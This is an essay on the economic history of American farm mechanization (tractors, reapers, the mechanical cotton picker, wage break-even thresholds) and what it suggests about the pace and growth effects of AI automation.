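Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers did not delay profitable tractor purchases. In their model, farmers face no barriers to adoption. They can rent any machine or animal, and each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land. Given the actual prices, wages, interest rates and tractor quality, the model closely reproduces the slow start and the later rapid growth in tractor use.

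Wages are a large part of this explanation. After inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1940s as in the 1920s, so price alone cannot explain why farmers bought so many more of them. But real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses took a lot of labor to feed and harness every day, so they became much less attractive when labor became expensive.

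The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Olmstead and Rhode's estimate for wages and prices is imprecise, because the standard errors on the two effects behind it are about 70% as large as the effects. Wages may therefore have mattered a good deal more than the 22% estimate suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri take the improvement of the tractor as given and don't try to explain why it took so long.

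Farmers probably made mostly reasonable choices, and the tractor still spread slowly. Engineers took until about 1940 to build one that could do nearly all of a horse's work, and labor was very cheap for much of the 1930s. AI might considerably shorten the engineering delay, but it is less clear that it would shorten a delay caused by cheap labor.

### Two centuries of wheat

In 1820 farmers cut wheat with a sickle and beat out the grain with a flail, a hinged wooden club. An acre took 50 to 60 hours of work and yielded about 20 bushels, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*. That is 250 to 300 hours per 100 bushels, the same range *History of American Agriculture* gives for the 1830s.

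By the 1890s, a farm with good horse-drawn machines needed 40 to 50 hours of labor, according to Goleta History's *Crop Production Advancements*. By the late 1980s, a farm with a large tractor and combine needed about 3 hours for the same output. Labor per bushel fell by just under 3% a year for more than 150 years, at about the same rate with horses as with tractors.

These figures describe well-equipped farms. National averages, which the US Department of Agriculture also estimated, fell much less steadily.

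| Period | Average hours per 100 bushels | Yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 233 | |
| 1900 | 108 | 1.3% |
| 1935–39 | 67 | 1.3% |
| 1965–69 | 11 | 5.8% |

The average farm got down to the 40 to 50 hours of a good 1890s farm only in the 1940s, about half a century later. Then it caught up very quickly. This pattern suggests that slow early progress is poor evidence that later progress will also be slow, at least for a technology that keeps improving.

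Machines caused only part of the later fall in hours of labor per bushel of wheat. Yields doubled between the late 1930s and the late 1960s, from about 13 to 27 bushels an acre, largely because of fertilizer and better varieties. Higher yields account for roughly 40% of the fall in hours per bushel over that period, and the rest came from fewer hours of work on each acre.

### How much farm growth came from automation?

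Farm productivity has grown unusually fast. Jones and Tonetti put total factor productivity growth in agriculture at 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, against 1.2% for private business overall. At those rates, productivity over 70 years grows about tenfold in agriculture and slightly more than doubles in private business. Output per farm worker grew even faster, rising 16-fold between 1948 and 2017, according to Western Livestock Journal's *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022).

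The 3.3% figure is high partly because it measures value added, which is what farms produce minus the seed, fuel, fertilizer and other supplies they buy. The Department of Agriculture's TFP measure, which counts these supplies as inputs, has risen by only about 1.5% a year, though farming has done well on either measure.

To find out how much of this growth depended on automation, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. A combine, for instance, would still have become faster each year.

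In this imaginary history, farm TFP growth is lower by at least 0.9 percentage points a year, or 28%. The paper's January version put the loss at 39% or more because it set σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3. In the newer version, private business as a whole loses 87% of its TFP growth.

When no new tasks are automated, growth slows because the tasks already automated account for a shrinking share of a farm's costs, as computers have in the wider economy. Capital earned 66% of farm income in 2021, but it would have earned at most 13% if automation had stopped in 1950. Any further improvement would have applied to that small share.

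Farming loses less than private business as a whole partly because more of its growth came from sources other than the advantage of machines over people. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, such sources could account for up to 1.5 percentage points of growth a year in farming, compared with roughly none in the wider private sector. Better seeds and fertilizer are obvious candidates, and the wheat yields also suggest that they contributed.

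The 28% figure leaves out most of the change from horses to tractors, because tractors already supplied 88% of farm pulling power in 1950, so it does not measure the contribution of farm mechanization as a whole. It also depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how many farm tasks machines had taken over. If automation was half as fast as those estimates imply, the speed advantage of farm machines over farm workers falls from 3.2 points a year to 0.7.

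### Why the national economy barely noticed

An industry's effect on national growth is roughly its productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. If productivity grows 3.3% a year in an industry that makes up half the economy, the industry adds 1.65 percentage points to national growth. With a 20% share it adds 0.66 points, and with a 2% share it adds less than 0.07.

Farming employed about half of American workers in the late 1800s, 20% in 1930, 6% in 1960 and under 2% today. Its share of national income was even smaller for most of this time, because farm workers earned less than other workers. By the time farm productivity was growing fastest, farming was too small to have much effect on overall economic growth.

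The industry shrank because people do not eat ten times as much when food becomes ten times cheaper. Take an economy of 100 workers, half of whom grow food. Suppose that people always want the same amount of food and that anyone who leaves farming is equally productive elsewhere.

| Output per farm worker | Farm workers | Other workers | Rise in non-food output since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
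| 1 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 17% |
| 8 | 6.3 | 93.8 | 7% |
| 16 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 3% |

Each row doubles farm productivity, but the gain in output of other goods shrinks from 50% to 3%. Even infinitely productive farms could only double that output, because only 50 workers could leave farming. In this economy, the benefit of farm machinery comes mostly from the work former farm workers do next. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor alone had saved the labor of about 1.7 million workers in the United States, equal to 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

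The faster the change happens, the more it adds to annual growth. Going from the first row to the last raises non-food output by 94%. Spread over 140 years, roughly the time it took American farming to shrink from half of employment to under 2%, this adds less than half a percentage point a year. Over ten years, it would add almost seven points a year. The farm record therefore doesn't rule out a burst of very fast growth from AI, because the gain from mechanization could be large and still hard to notice when spread over so many years.

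### Is the Industrial Revolution a better guide?

England's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case in which replacing a scarce input, in this case land, did raise growth permanently. Before coal came into wide use, land supplied most of the economy's energy, as firewood, food for workers and feed for horses. When the population grew, more people had to share the same fields, and wages fell.

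The economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson reconstructed this history in a 2025 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. England's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800. Growth that fast would have cut wages by more than a quarter in medieval times, but this time wages stagnated. They then rose more in the 60 years after 1800 than in the 200 years before.

Land rents help explain why growth sped up. They stayed almost flat, even though more people and more capital competing for the same land should have pushed them up sharply. The economy must therefore have come to depend less on land. This change coincided with the spread of steam engines, which ran on coal and so needed very little land for fuel. In the economists' model, the reduced dependence on land accounts for a large part of the faster growth.

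A fall in land's share of income can speed up growth even if nobody becomes better at farming or weaving. Suppose land earns 40% of all income, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and other inputs is 1, and the amount of land is fixed. Doubling the number of workers and the amount of capital then raises output by only 52%. If land's share falls to 10%, the same doubling raises output by 87%.

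Labor, which earns about two-thirds of US income, could now be in the position land was in then. On this view, farming is the wrong precedent because farm machines improved one shrinking industry, while AI could remove a limit on the whole economy.

We can check this argument against the tractor, which replaced land as well as labor. Before the tractor arrived, horses ate the produce of about 22% of American cropland. Replacing them freed 79 million acres of cropland and most of another 80 million acres of pasture for other uses. Coal had made the same kind of substitution possible in England. But the tractor didn't cause a takeoff, probably because a shortage of land was no longer holding back the American economy. Replacing an input greatly speeds up national growth only if the whole economy is short of it.

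Labor passes that test easily, but it is harder to say how much of it AI can replace. Coal sped up growth without replacing land in every use, since England still grew food in fields. Growth was still modest by the standards of the AI debate, with British income per person rising only about 1% a year in the mid-nineteenth century. That was several times the earlier rate, so it fits the definition of a takeoff except for its cause. However, it came about a century after the first practical steam engine.

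The Industrial Revolution therefore seems a better guide than farming to an economy in which AI and robots can do most kinds of work. Farming is the better guide if AI takes over cognitive tasks and leaves most physical ones to people, because spending would then shift toward the physical tasks, much as it shifted away from food. There is little sign so far that machines are taking over most kinds of work, since labor's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

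An earlier sign might come from the AI industry. Economists could measure what share of costs goes to workers at each stage of its supply chain, including chip factories, power stations and data-center construction. If that share fell toward zero while the industry grew to dominate the economy, AI would be replacing labor much as coal replaced land.

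## Why was cutting wheat mechanized a century before picking cotton?

Cyrus McCormick's reaper cut wheat in 1831. In 1931 two brothers from Texas, John and Mack Rust, showed that a machine could pick a bale of cotton in a day. Much of the hundred-year gap comes from how the two plants ripen. A field of wheat ripens all at once, so a reaper can cut every stalk it meets. Cotton bolls, the pods that hold the fiber, open over several weeks, so a picker has to pull fiber from the open ones without harming the closed ones. People do this by sight and touch, which are hard to automate according to Moravec's paradox, but the machine that finally picked cotton worked without either.

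### Why easy skills can be hard to automate

Robotics researcher Hans Moravec described the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but he thought it "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. For a chess-playing robot, for example, moving the piece is harder than choosing the move.

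Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so they have evolved to do both extremely well and mostly without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. On this account, picking up a cup feels easier than arithmetic because people are much better at it.

Machines should have the most trouble with skills that are both old and valuable for survival. A skill's age alone doesn't fully explain the difficulty, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. Erdil argues that an animal gains little from communicating well if the others communicate badly, so evolution put little pressure on the skill.

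Genes can specify only the brain's general design and the way it learns, not these skills themselves, because the genome holds far less information than the brain's connections. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections about 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times as much. A child still has to learn to pick cotton, but is born with a brain that is very good at learning such skills.

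Erdil also explains that the paradox surprises people because we tend to judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. A few mathematicians are many times more productive than their colleagues, while nearly every adult can pick up an egg. But almost everyone is good at skills that evolution has optimized heavily, so those skills look easy even when they are very hard to reproduce in a machine.

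This gives a rough way to forecast automation. The larger the gap between the best people and typical people with the same training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task. So Erdil expected AI to automate software engineering and the reasoning parts of research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The prediction has held up well in its first two years, since AI agents now finish programming tasks that would take a person a week and have made much less progress on plumbing. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the idea to the whole US labor market, using differences in performance between people as one of four indicators.

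### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in January 2026 that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for AI, and vice versa. A proper test would score a broad sample of tasks by how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers have instead drawn on the tasks that interest them, according to his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Nobody discusses the thousands of tasks programmers solve that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe. Few researchers work on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices.

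Suppose there are 400 tasks, of which 100 are easy for both people and AI, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for AI. We then can't predict whether a task is easy for AI from whether it is easy for people. But if we forget the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an earlier blog post, makes the same argument and concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are probably unrelated.

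This objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. It is weaker against Moravec's own claim, which compares two particular kinds of skill. Tic-tac-toe fits that claim because it is a reasoning task that is easy for computers.

Narayanan has two further arguments that do apply to the narrower claim. One is that the reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in closed settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, while reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which was hard to build into AI. This argument has weakened quickly. Narayanan described AI reasoning in scientific research as "still very much unsolved", but by the end of the same year a model had solved open problems in the physics of black holes.

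The other argument concerns computer vision, once a standard example of a skill machines could not master. It improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers ran learning methods from the 1980s on graphics chips. Most of those ideas predated Moravec's book. So even if the paradox correctly identifies which skills are hard for machines, it is a poor guide to how long they will stay hard.

Evidence from farming partly avoids the problem of selection, because a farmer has to do every task between plowing and harvest, whether or not inventors find it interesting. The farm record can show whether the tasks that needed more perception and dexterity were mechanized later. It can't test the claim about reasoning, since these are all physical tasks that most adults could learn.

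### Ranking five farm tasks

The table scores five tasks on three demands: selection (distinguishing what to take from what to leave), gentleness (not damaging the crop or the plant), and adjustment (coping with differences in position, shape and ground). The scores are rough judgments, and the machine dates are those given earlier.

| Task | Selection | Gentleness | Adjustment | First working machine | General US use |
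|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing | None | Low | Low | 1780s | 1860s |
| Plowing | None | None | Some | 1892 (gasoline tractor) | about 1960 |
| Reaping | None | Some | Some | 1831 | about 1880 |
| Picking cotton | High | Some | High | 1930s | late 1960s |
| Picking fresh fruit | High | High | High | Varies by crop | People still pick most of it |

Threshing is the easiest of the harvest tasks for a machine, because workers bring the crop to it and it beats every ear in the same way. A reaper has to cross uneven ground without shaking the ripe grain loose. A machine that picks cotton also has to choose which bolls to pick, and one that picks fresh fruit has to avoid bruising it as well.

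Four of the five tasks fall in the expected order. The exception is plowing, which requires almost no delicacy, yet tractors took it over long after the reaper and the thresher had spread. Animals already supplied the pulling power, and farmers couldn't replace them until engines became lighter, so the delay had nothing to do with Moravec's paradox.

The ranking only weakly supports the paradox. Four tasks would fall in the right order by chance one time in 24, and anyone who scores them today already knows which were mechanized last. Comparisons within a single crop are more convincing.

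Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separates the seeds from picked cotton, came into use around the start of the nineteenth century, more than a hundred years before a practical mechanical picker. Both tasks involved the same crop and the same cheap labor, but the gin worked on loose fiber that people had already selected and carried to it, while a mechanical picker had to harvest from living plants.

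On the Texas plains, the cotton plants were small and the bolls ripened together. In 1926 farmers there had too few workers to pick the crop, so they built thousands of sleds, which were wagon beds with a row of long teeth at the front. Horses or mules dragged a sled along the row, and the teeth combed everything off the plants. In a 1928 article that appears in PRINT's *Lessons From Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*, the Atlanta cotton broker Frank Inman wrote that one man with a sled could harvest 12 to 15 bales a day. If the figure is right, a homemade sled harvested more than twice as much as the Rusts' celebrated machine did in its best test several years later.

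The labor shortage gave Texans an extra reason to try the sled, so the plants were not the only difference. But stripping machines failed when inventors tried them in the Mississippi Delta, where the plants were taller and thicker. In most of the South, bolls opened at different times, so workers picked each field about three times. A machine that stripped the plants on the first pass would have ruined the later pickings.

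### Eighty years of failed pickers

Matthews recounts in *Rust and Boll* that hundreds of people tried to build a cotton picker between 1850 and 1930. The McCormick family had spent decades building the reaper, with help from Jo Anderson, a man they enslaved, but the cotton picker was harder to build. By the early twentieth century, many people considered it impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

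Inventors tried several quite different approaches:

- **Toothed wheels.** Rembert and Prescott (1850), in *Improvement in picking cotton from the bolls in the field*, patented a machine that first whipped the plants to knock off leaves and open the bolls. Toothed disks and cylinders then pulled out the fiber.
- **Mechanical arms.** Peter Haring of Texas spent much of the 1890s on a machine with picking arms. When the McCormick company drove it down a row four or five times, its technicians could not tell whether it had picked anything. The arms pushed the bolls aside or broke them off, and dropped most of what they caught.
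- **Static electricity.** Electrically charged belts were supposed to attract the fiber out of the boll.
- **Suction.** Workers held hoses up to the bolls, and a vacuum tank sucked in the cotton.

International Harvester, the company that grew out of McCormick's business, tested a suction machine against one experienced field hand near Dallas in September 1924. The machine had four hoses, with a man on each. After an hour, the field hand was more than 50 yards ahead and had picked cleaner cotton, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*.

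The company concluded that a practical machine would have to remove "the human element" entirely. This conclusion was self-serving, since it blamed the men at the hoses, but it contained a useful insight. The suction machine had mechanized only the easy part, pulling out the fiber. Workers still had to find and reach for each boll, and four men holding heavy hoses did this more slowly than one man with free hands.

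A more promising design used spindles, thin rods that spin and wind the fiber around themselves. The historian Donald Holley dates this idea to 1850 too, although the teeth in Rembert and Prescott's patent were fixed to wheels and did not spin separately. Angus Campbell of Chicago built a spindle picker in 1889 and took improved versions south every year for two decades, but the machines always collected too many leaves.

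Spindles had to grip the cotton firmly and then let it go. Barbed spindles gripped well, but the cotton was hard to remove and soon clogged them. Smooth spindles were easy to clean but left fiber in the boll or dropped it on the ground. Charles Berry of Greenville, Mississippi, wrote in Time's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* that this waste had led most inventors to choose barbs. Clarence Hagen, International Harvester's chief engineer, tried spindles of many lengths, widths and shapes in the 1920s, but workers still had to scrape off a paste of sap, dirt and fiber with pocket knives.

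### The Rust brothers' wet spindle

John Rust had picked cotton as a boy and learned engineering by correspondence. One night in 1927, he remembered that cotton stuck to his fingers when the morning dew was on it, and that his grandmother used to wet the spindle of her spinning wheel. He got out of bed, licked a nail and twirled it in some cotton. The cotton clung to the nail, so a smooth, wet spindle could grip cotton.

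His brother Mack, who had a degree in mechanical engineering, joined him in 1928. They attached ten cotton stalks with ten tufts each to a plank in their sister's yard, and their first machine picked 97 of the 100 tufts. It did far worse in a real field. After improvements, it picked a bale in one day at Waco, Texas, in 1931. In 1933 a better version picked five bales in a day at the Delta Experiment Station in Stoneville, Mississippi.

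Someone picking by hand gathered about 100 pounds of cotton a day. Two-thirds of that weight was seed, so a 500-pound bale took 1,500 pounds of picked cotton, or 15 days' work. The 1931 machine was therefore 15 times as fast as a hand picker, and the 1933 machine 75 times as fast. (Matthews gives the 75-fold figure for 1931, but it fits only the five-bale test.)

At a public demonstration in August 1936, also near Stoneville, the machine picked 400 pounds in an hour, according to Time's *Science*. Over a ten-hour day, that would be about 2.7 bales. But all these comparisons depend on how fast a person is assumed to pick by hand. *Modern business geography* estimates that picking a bale by hand took only six days, which makes the machine's advantage much smaller.

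| Test | Bales a day | Speed-up at 15 days a bale | Speed-up at 6 days a bale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waco, 1931 | 1 | 15 times | 6 times |
| Stoneville, 1933 | 5 | 75 times | 30 times |
| Stoneville, 1936 | about 2.7 | 40 times | 16 times |

The wide range among hand pickers also fits poorly with Erdil's forecasting rule that large differences between people are a sign that a task will be easy to automate. The man who beat the suction machine in 1924 could pick up to 400 pounds in a day, four times the average, so by this rule cotton picking should have looked fairly promising. But some of the difference probably came from practice and stamina, which Erdil tries to exclude, and he treats such differences as only one clue among many.

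In 1936, planters worried about the quality of the machine's work, not its speed. Observers guessed that it took 50% to 75% of the cotton on its first pass, and it picked up more leaves than a person would. One Mississippi grower complained that "it wastes too much cotton and gets too much trash."

The figures in Time's report suggest this objection was sensible. The machine cost $1 an hour to run and took 3.75 hours to pick a bale, which comes to $3.75. Leaves and stains lowered the bale's value by $3 to $7. Picking a bale by hand cost about $9 at the wages of the late 1930s. A planter would therefore have saved about $2 a bale at best and lost about $2 at worst, before counting the price of the machine and the value of the cotton it left behind.

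The Rusts' company never solved these problems. The brothers had raised about $30,000 by 1931 and found more investors in Memphis, but they could build only a few machines at a time. In one unusually wet season their pickers sank into the mud. Parts wore out, and the spindles bent and struck their guards. John Rust kept putting off production because he thought the design needed more work. In 1940 the brothers sold their shop equipment, and the company soon collapsed.

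International Harvester could afford to keep funding unsuccessful designs for longer, and it spent $5.25 million on spindle pickers over two decades, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*. Hagen had noticed the Rusts' patent application and found that water kept the spindles clean and made them grip. In 1940 he turned the machine around, so that the tractor backed down the row and the spindles reached each plant before the wheels could knock any cotton off.

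International Harvester announced in December 1942 that its picker, which had wet, barbed spindles, was ready for production. The Rusts had also used wet spindles, but John Rust had rejected barbs because he thought they would never release the cotton, and earlier inventors had failed with them. When International Harvester began commercial production in 1948, its machines used "moistened, barbed spindles", as Heinicke and Grove (2008) describe in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*.

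### How a blind machine picks only the open bolls

A person picking cotton looks for an open boll, reaches for it and pulls out the fiber. A spindle picker doesn't need to look for the bolls. In a caption from about 1927, International Harvester explained that the spindles were so close together that "at least one of them will come in contact with every open boll" (Wisconsin Historical Society, *Farmall Regular and Experimental Cotton Picker*).

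Modern pickers still work in much the same way. Wanjura, Baker and Barnes (2017) describe the steps:

1. The machine drives along the row, and metal plates press each whole plant against the spindles.
2. The spindles spin about 4,200 times a minute. Their barbs hook the loose fiber in an open boll and wind it up.
3. The drums that carry the spindles turn at the same speed as the machine moves forward, so the spindles enter and leave the plant without dragging sideways through it.
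4. Rotating pads unwind the cotton and push it off the pointed end of each spindle.
5. Wet pads wash off the sap and leave the spindles slightly sticky for the next plant.

Each row passes between two drums, or past two drums on the same side, with about 430 to 640 spindles in all. A closed boll has no loose fiber for the barbs to catch, so the spindles mostly don't pull it off the plant. The machine still has to select open bolls, but this physical difference lets it do so without sensing which ones are open.

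The Rusts' machine also did not have to find the cotton, because it brought the whole plant to the spindles. Their patent, *Cotton picking machine* (1933), describes springy metal bars that guide each plant and lift its low branches so that every part carrying cotton comes within the spindles' reach.

Other successful farm machines also avoid the need for human skill. A reaper, for instance, cuts all the stalks without aiming at any of them. The cotton picker is more surprising because picking cotton appeared to need eyes and fingers. The inventors who built arms to pluck the cotton, or gave hoses to workers who could see it, did worse than those who designed machines that didn't need to locate it.

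Spindle pickers can't see the cotton, so they miss some of it and pick up waste. They usually collect 85% to 90% of the crop, less than the Rusts' first machine managed on its plank. Each bale contains about 150 pounds of leaves, sticks and other waste, which the gin has to remove. Stripping machines, which developed from the Texas sled, collect 97% to 99% of the cotton, but with about 375 pounds of waste per bale, even after cleaning it in the field. Farmers accept these losses because the machines are fast and the waste is removable. The picker did not solve the whole problem alone, since farmers also prepare the plants with chemicals and grow varieties that suit the machines.

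### What this means for forecasts based on the paradox

Moravec's paradox is about how hard it is to give a machine a human skill, but an employer may care only about the result. A forecast that a job is safe from automation because it takes good eyes and hands therefore also has to show that nobody will find a way to do the job without them.

That is easy to believe for some jobs. Cotton suited a machine that couldn't see because the plants stood in long rows, so the machine could repeat one movement millions of times, and because open bolls differed physically from everything around them. Mistakes also cost little, since a missed boll was worth almost nothing and a leaf in the fiber only lowered the price. Fresh peaches also grow in rows, but a machine that squeezed every peach to find the ripe ones would spoil the crop. Plumbing doesn't even have a regular layout, since the pipes are in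 a different place in every house, and a mistake can flood the house.

Erdil's prediction that plumbers and surgeons will be among the last workers to be replaced is therefore more convincing than a general claim about manual jobs. It also fits the findings of *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), which compares results across tests of robot manipulation and finds that the hardest remaining tasks are open-ended or set in randomized scenes. Companies can often remove that variety from a warehouse or factory by changing the layout, but a plumber has to work around the existing layout of each house.

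Hundreds of inventors spent eighty years looking for a workaround, however, so the cotton picker is not a reason to expect quick ones. Part of the delay came from nobody having the right idea, since an inventor in 1850 could have licked a nail and twirled it in cotton. But a machine that spun hundreds of spindles was also much easier to drive from a tractor than from a wheel behind a mule. And many of the machine's faults showed up only in the field, during a harvest that lasted three or four months a year. International Harvester's engineers stretched the season by starting in southern Texas in July and following the ripening crop north.

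Forecasts of the cotton picker at the time erred in both directions. In the 1936 letter to Time, Berry expected machines to harvest a large share of southern cotton within five years. In 1938 Scientific American predicted that mechanization was 25 to 50 years away. International Harvester had a commercial machine ready only four years later, so its prediction looks far too pessimistic about the engineering. But machines did not pick 10% of the US crop until 1951, or 90% until about 1967, 29 years after the prediction.

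## How did labor supply and wages decide when farms mechanized?

Farmers bought a machine when it cost less than the labor it replaced, so cheap labor could keep a working machine out of the fields for years. Hand picking was so cheap in Mississippi in 1940 that a mechanical cotton picker would have lost money on almost any farm. By 1948 the price of hand picking had risen nearly fivefold, and the machine had begun to pay. Sudden labor shortages also made farmers mechanize quickly, but mostly where a suitable machine already existed.

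### When does a machine pay?

Some of a machine's costs, such as fuel and repairs, depend on how much work it does. Others are fixed, such as interest on the purchase price and the value the machine loses each year as it ages. The machine pays when

acres × (wage × hours saved per acre − running cost per acre) > fixed cost per year

The break-even wage makes the two sides equal. Above it, the machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces:

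break-even wage = (fixed cost per year ÷ acres + running cost per acre) ÷ hours saved per acre

Suppose a machine costs $1,000 a year to own and $20 an acre to run, and saves ten hours of work per acre.

| Acres | Fixed cost per acre | Break-even wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 | $7.00 |
| 50 | $20 | $4.00 |
| 200 | $5 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $2.10 |

Large farms buy first because they can spread the fixed cost over more land. But no farm would use this machine at a wage below $2 an hour, because running it would cost more than the labor it saves. Engineers can lower the break-even wage by making the machine cheaper or making it save more hours.

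Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, warns that comparing wages with the price of a machine is only a first step, since the machine may damage the crop or require a different farm layout. The farmer also has to guess what wages will be over the machine's life. But owning a machine protects the farmer from having no workers in harvest week, a benefit the going wage does not fully reflect.

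### Why the reaper took twenty years to catch on

Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers bought few of either until the mid-1850s, as Rhodes recounts in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (2016). The traditional explanation for the surge in sales was the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and raised wheat prices. In the 1960s the Stanford economist Paul David proposed another explanation, that most American farms had been too small for a reaper to pay until railroad building in the Midwest drove up wages and made reapers worthwhile on smaller farms.

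David ignored running costs, which makes the rule very simple. He estimated that a reaper saved 0.273 days of work per acre, and that each year it cost its owner 13% of its price, 10% in lost value and 3% in interest. Around 1850 a reaper cost as much as 97.6 days of farm labor, so the smallest acreage on which it paid was

0.13 × 97.6 ÷ 0.273 = 46 acres of grain

By the mid-1850s the price of a reaper had fallen to 73.8 days of a laborer's wages, so a farm needed only 35 acres of grain to justify buying one. The average farm's grain acreage also rose from about 25 to 30, which left it only 5 acres short of the threshold, compared with about 21 before. The lower price of reapers relative to labor accounted for about 70% of this change.

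The economist Alan Olmstead objected that farmers could buy a reaper together and use it on other people's land. Using random samples from McCormick's sales ledgers, Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, found that two or more farmers had jointly bought 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859. Owners also cut their neighbors' grain for a fee. One told a manufacturer that he had used his machine on his own farm and some fifteen others, but this account comes from the manufacturer's advertisement. With much more data, Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that a surprisingly large number of early buyers had small farms, and that local markets for reaping services helped the machine spread.

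But sharing makes the twenty-year delay harder to explain. A reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season. By David's figures, neighbors who shared one to cut that much grain could have saved money around 1850 even if wages had been less than half what they were.

The most likely explanation is that early reapers worked poorly. McCormick sold two in 1840 and later admitted that they were not very useful. Some farmers complained that Hussey's machine clogged in damp grain. Reapers also wore out quickly. In the 1850s a committee of the Illinois State Agricultural Society assumed that they lasted five years, half as long as David assumed. If the committee was right, David's formula raises the mid-1850s threshold from 35 acres to 62, about twice the grain acreage of an average farm. McCormick's sales rose from 29 reapers in 1843 to more than 5,000 in 1859, as the machines improved and the company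 learned to sell them.

Farmers in Ontario adopted the reaper about a decade later than those in the United States. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, compared a threshold like David's with the full range of farm sizes, not just the average. Better machines explained most of the reaper's spread, followed by larger grain acreages. Changes in wages and machine prices mattered least, the opposite of David's conclusion. Pomfret found no evidence that Ontario farmers shared reapers, so the threshold may describe them better than farmers in Illinois.

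Pomfret also showed why adoption can speed up suddenly. A small rise in wages brings in few buyers when most farms are far below the threshold, but many once a lot of farms are just below it. Slow early sales are therefore weak evidence of how fast a machine will spread later.

### Dear labor or cheap machines?

Northern farmers bought more reapers and mowers during the American Civil War than in all the years before it. Historians usually explained this by the loss of young men to the army, which raised farm wages. Olmstead's *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture* also looked at machine prices.

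Farm wages rose by perhaps 50% to 60% during the war, less than prices in general. But McCormick kept its reapers at their prewar price until 1864 and then raised it by only about 15%, even though the company was paying almost three times as much for iron and coal. The price of a reaper, measured in days of farm labor, therefore fell by roughly a quarter.

Competition kept the price of reapers down. Several of McCormick's key patents had expired in the 1850s, and the number of firms making reapers and mowers rose from 73 in 1860 to about 200 in 1864. Olmstead concludes that sales would have grown quickly even without the war. The war also hindered adoption, because reapers needed horses and the army took them. By 1866 the northern states had 8% fewer horses and mules than in 1860.

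A machine can therefore become profitable for farmers without a shortage of workers, if manufacturers make it cheaply enough. This matters for AI, which could make robots cheaper to design and build even if it also made manual labor cheaper.

### What cotton picking cost

Cotton planters paid by weight, so the break-even wage for the mechanical picker is a rate per 100 pounds. Analysts at International Harvester put it at about $2.50. According to Matthews, hand pickers in Mississippi earned an average of 57 cents per 100 pounds in 1940, $1.10 in 1941 and $2.80 in 1948. A bale takes 1,500 pounds of picked cotton, so the cost per bale is 15 times the rate per 100 pounds.

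| | Per 100 pounds | Per bale |
|---|---|---|
| Hand picking, 1940 | $0.57 | $8.55 |
| Hand picking, 1941 | $1.10 | $16.50 |
| Break-even price | $2.50 | $37.50 |
| Hand picking, 1948 | $2.80 | $42.00 |

Inflation explains some of this rise, since consumer prices went up by about 70% between 1940 and 1948. Adjusted for inflation, the break-even price was about $1.45 in 1940, and hand picking still cost less than half that. The Rust brothers, whose company collapsed that year, might have failed even with a reliable machine and a large factory.

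By 1948 hand picking cost 12% more than the break-even price, a fairly small margin. International Harvester was selling the machine, so its estimate of that price may have been optimistic. The true break-even price was also higher on small farms. This helps explain why it was almost another twenty years before the picker took over. People picked all of Louisiana's cotton by hand in 1948, and less than 0.05% of it in 1972.

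Heinicke and Grove concluded that the South's traditions, laws and contracts did little to slow the spread of the mechanical picker. Sharecropping was one possible obstacle. Many planters kept sharecroppers, tenants who paid their rent with part of the crop, on yearly contracts that guaranteed enough workers at harvest time. A planter who still needed those families for weeding had less reason to buy a machine for picking.

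### Did the pickers leave before the machines came?

Matthews argues that workers left for better jobs and wages rose before planters bought machines to replace them. Southern newspapers in the 1930s had feared that the mechanical cotton picker would instead put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. The *Jackson Daily News* wanted the Rusts' machine and its plans sunk in the Mississippi River.

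The dates support this for the 1940s. Pay for picking nearly doubled in 1941, as the military draft and war factories drew workers away. International Harvester did not mass-produce its picker until 1949, partly because steel was scarce during the war, so the machine cannot have caused those workers to leave.

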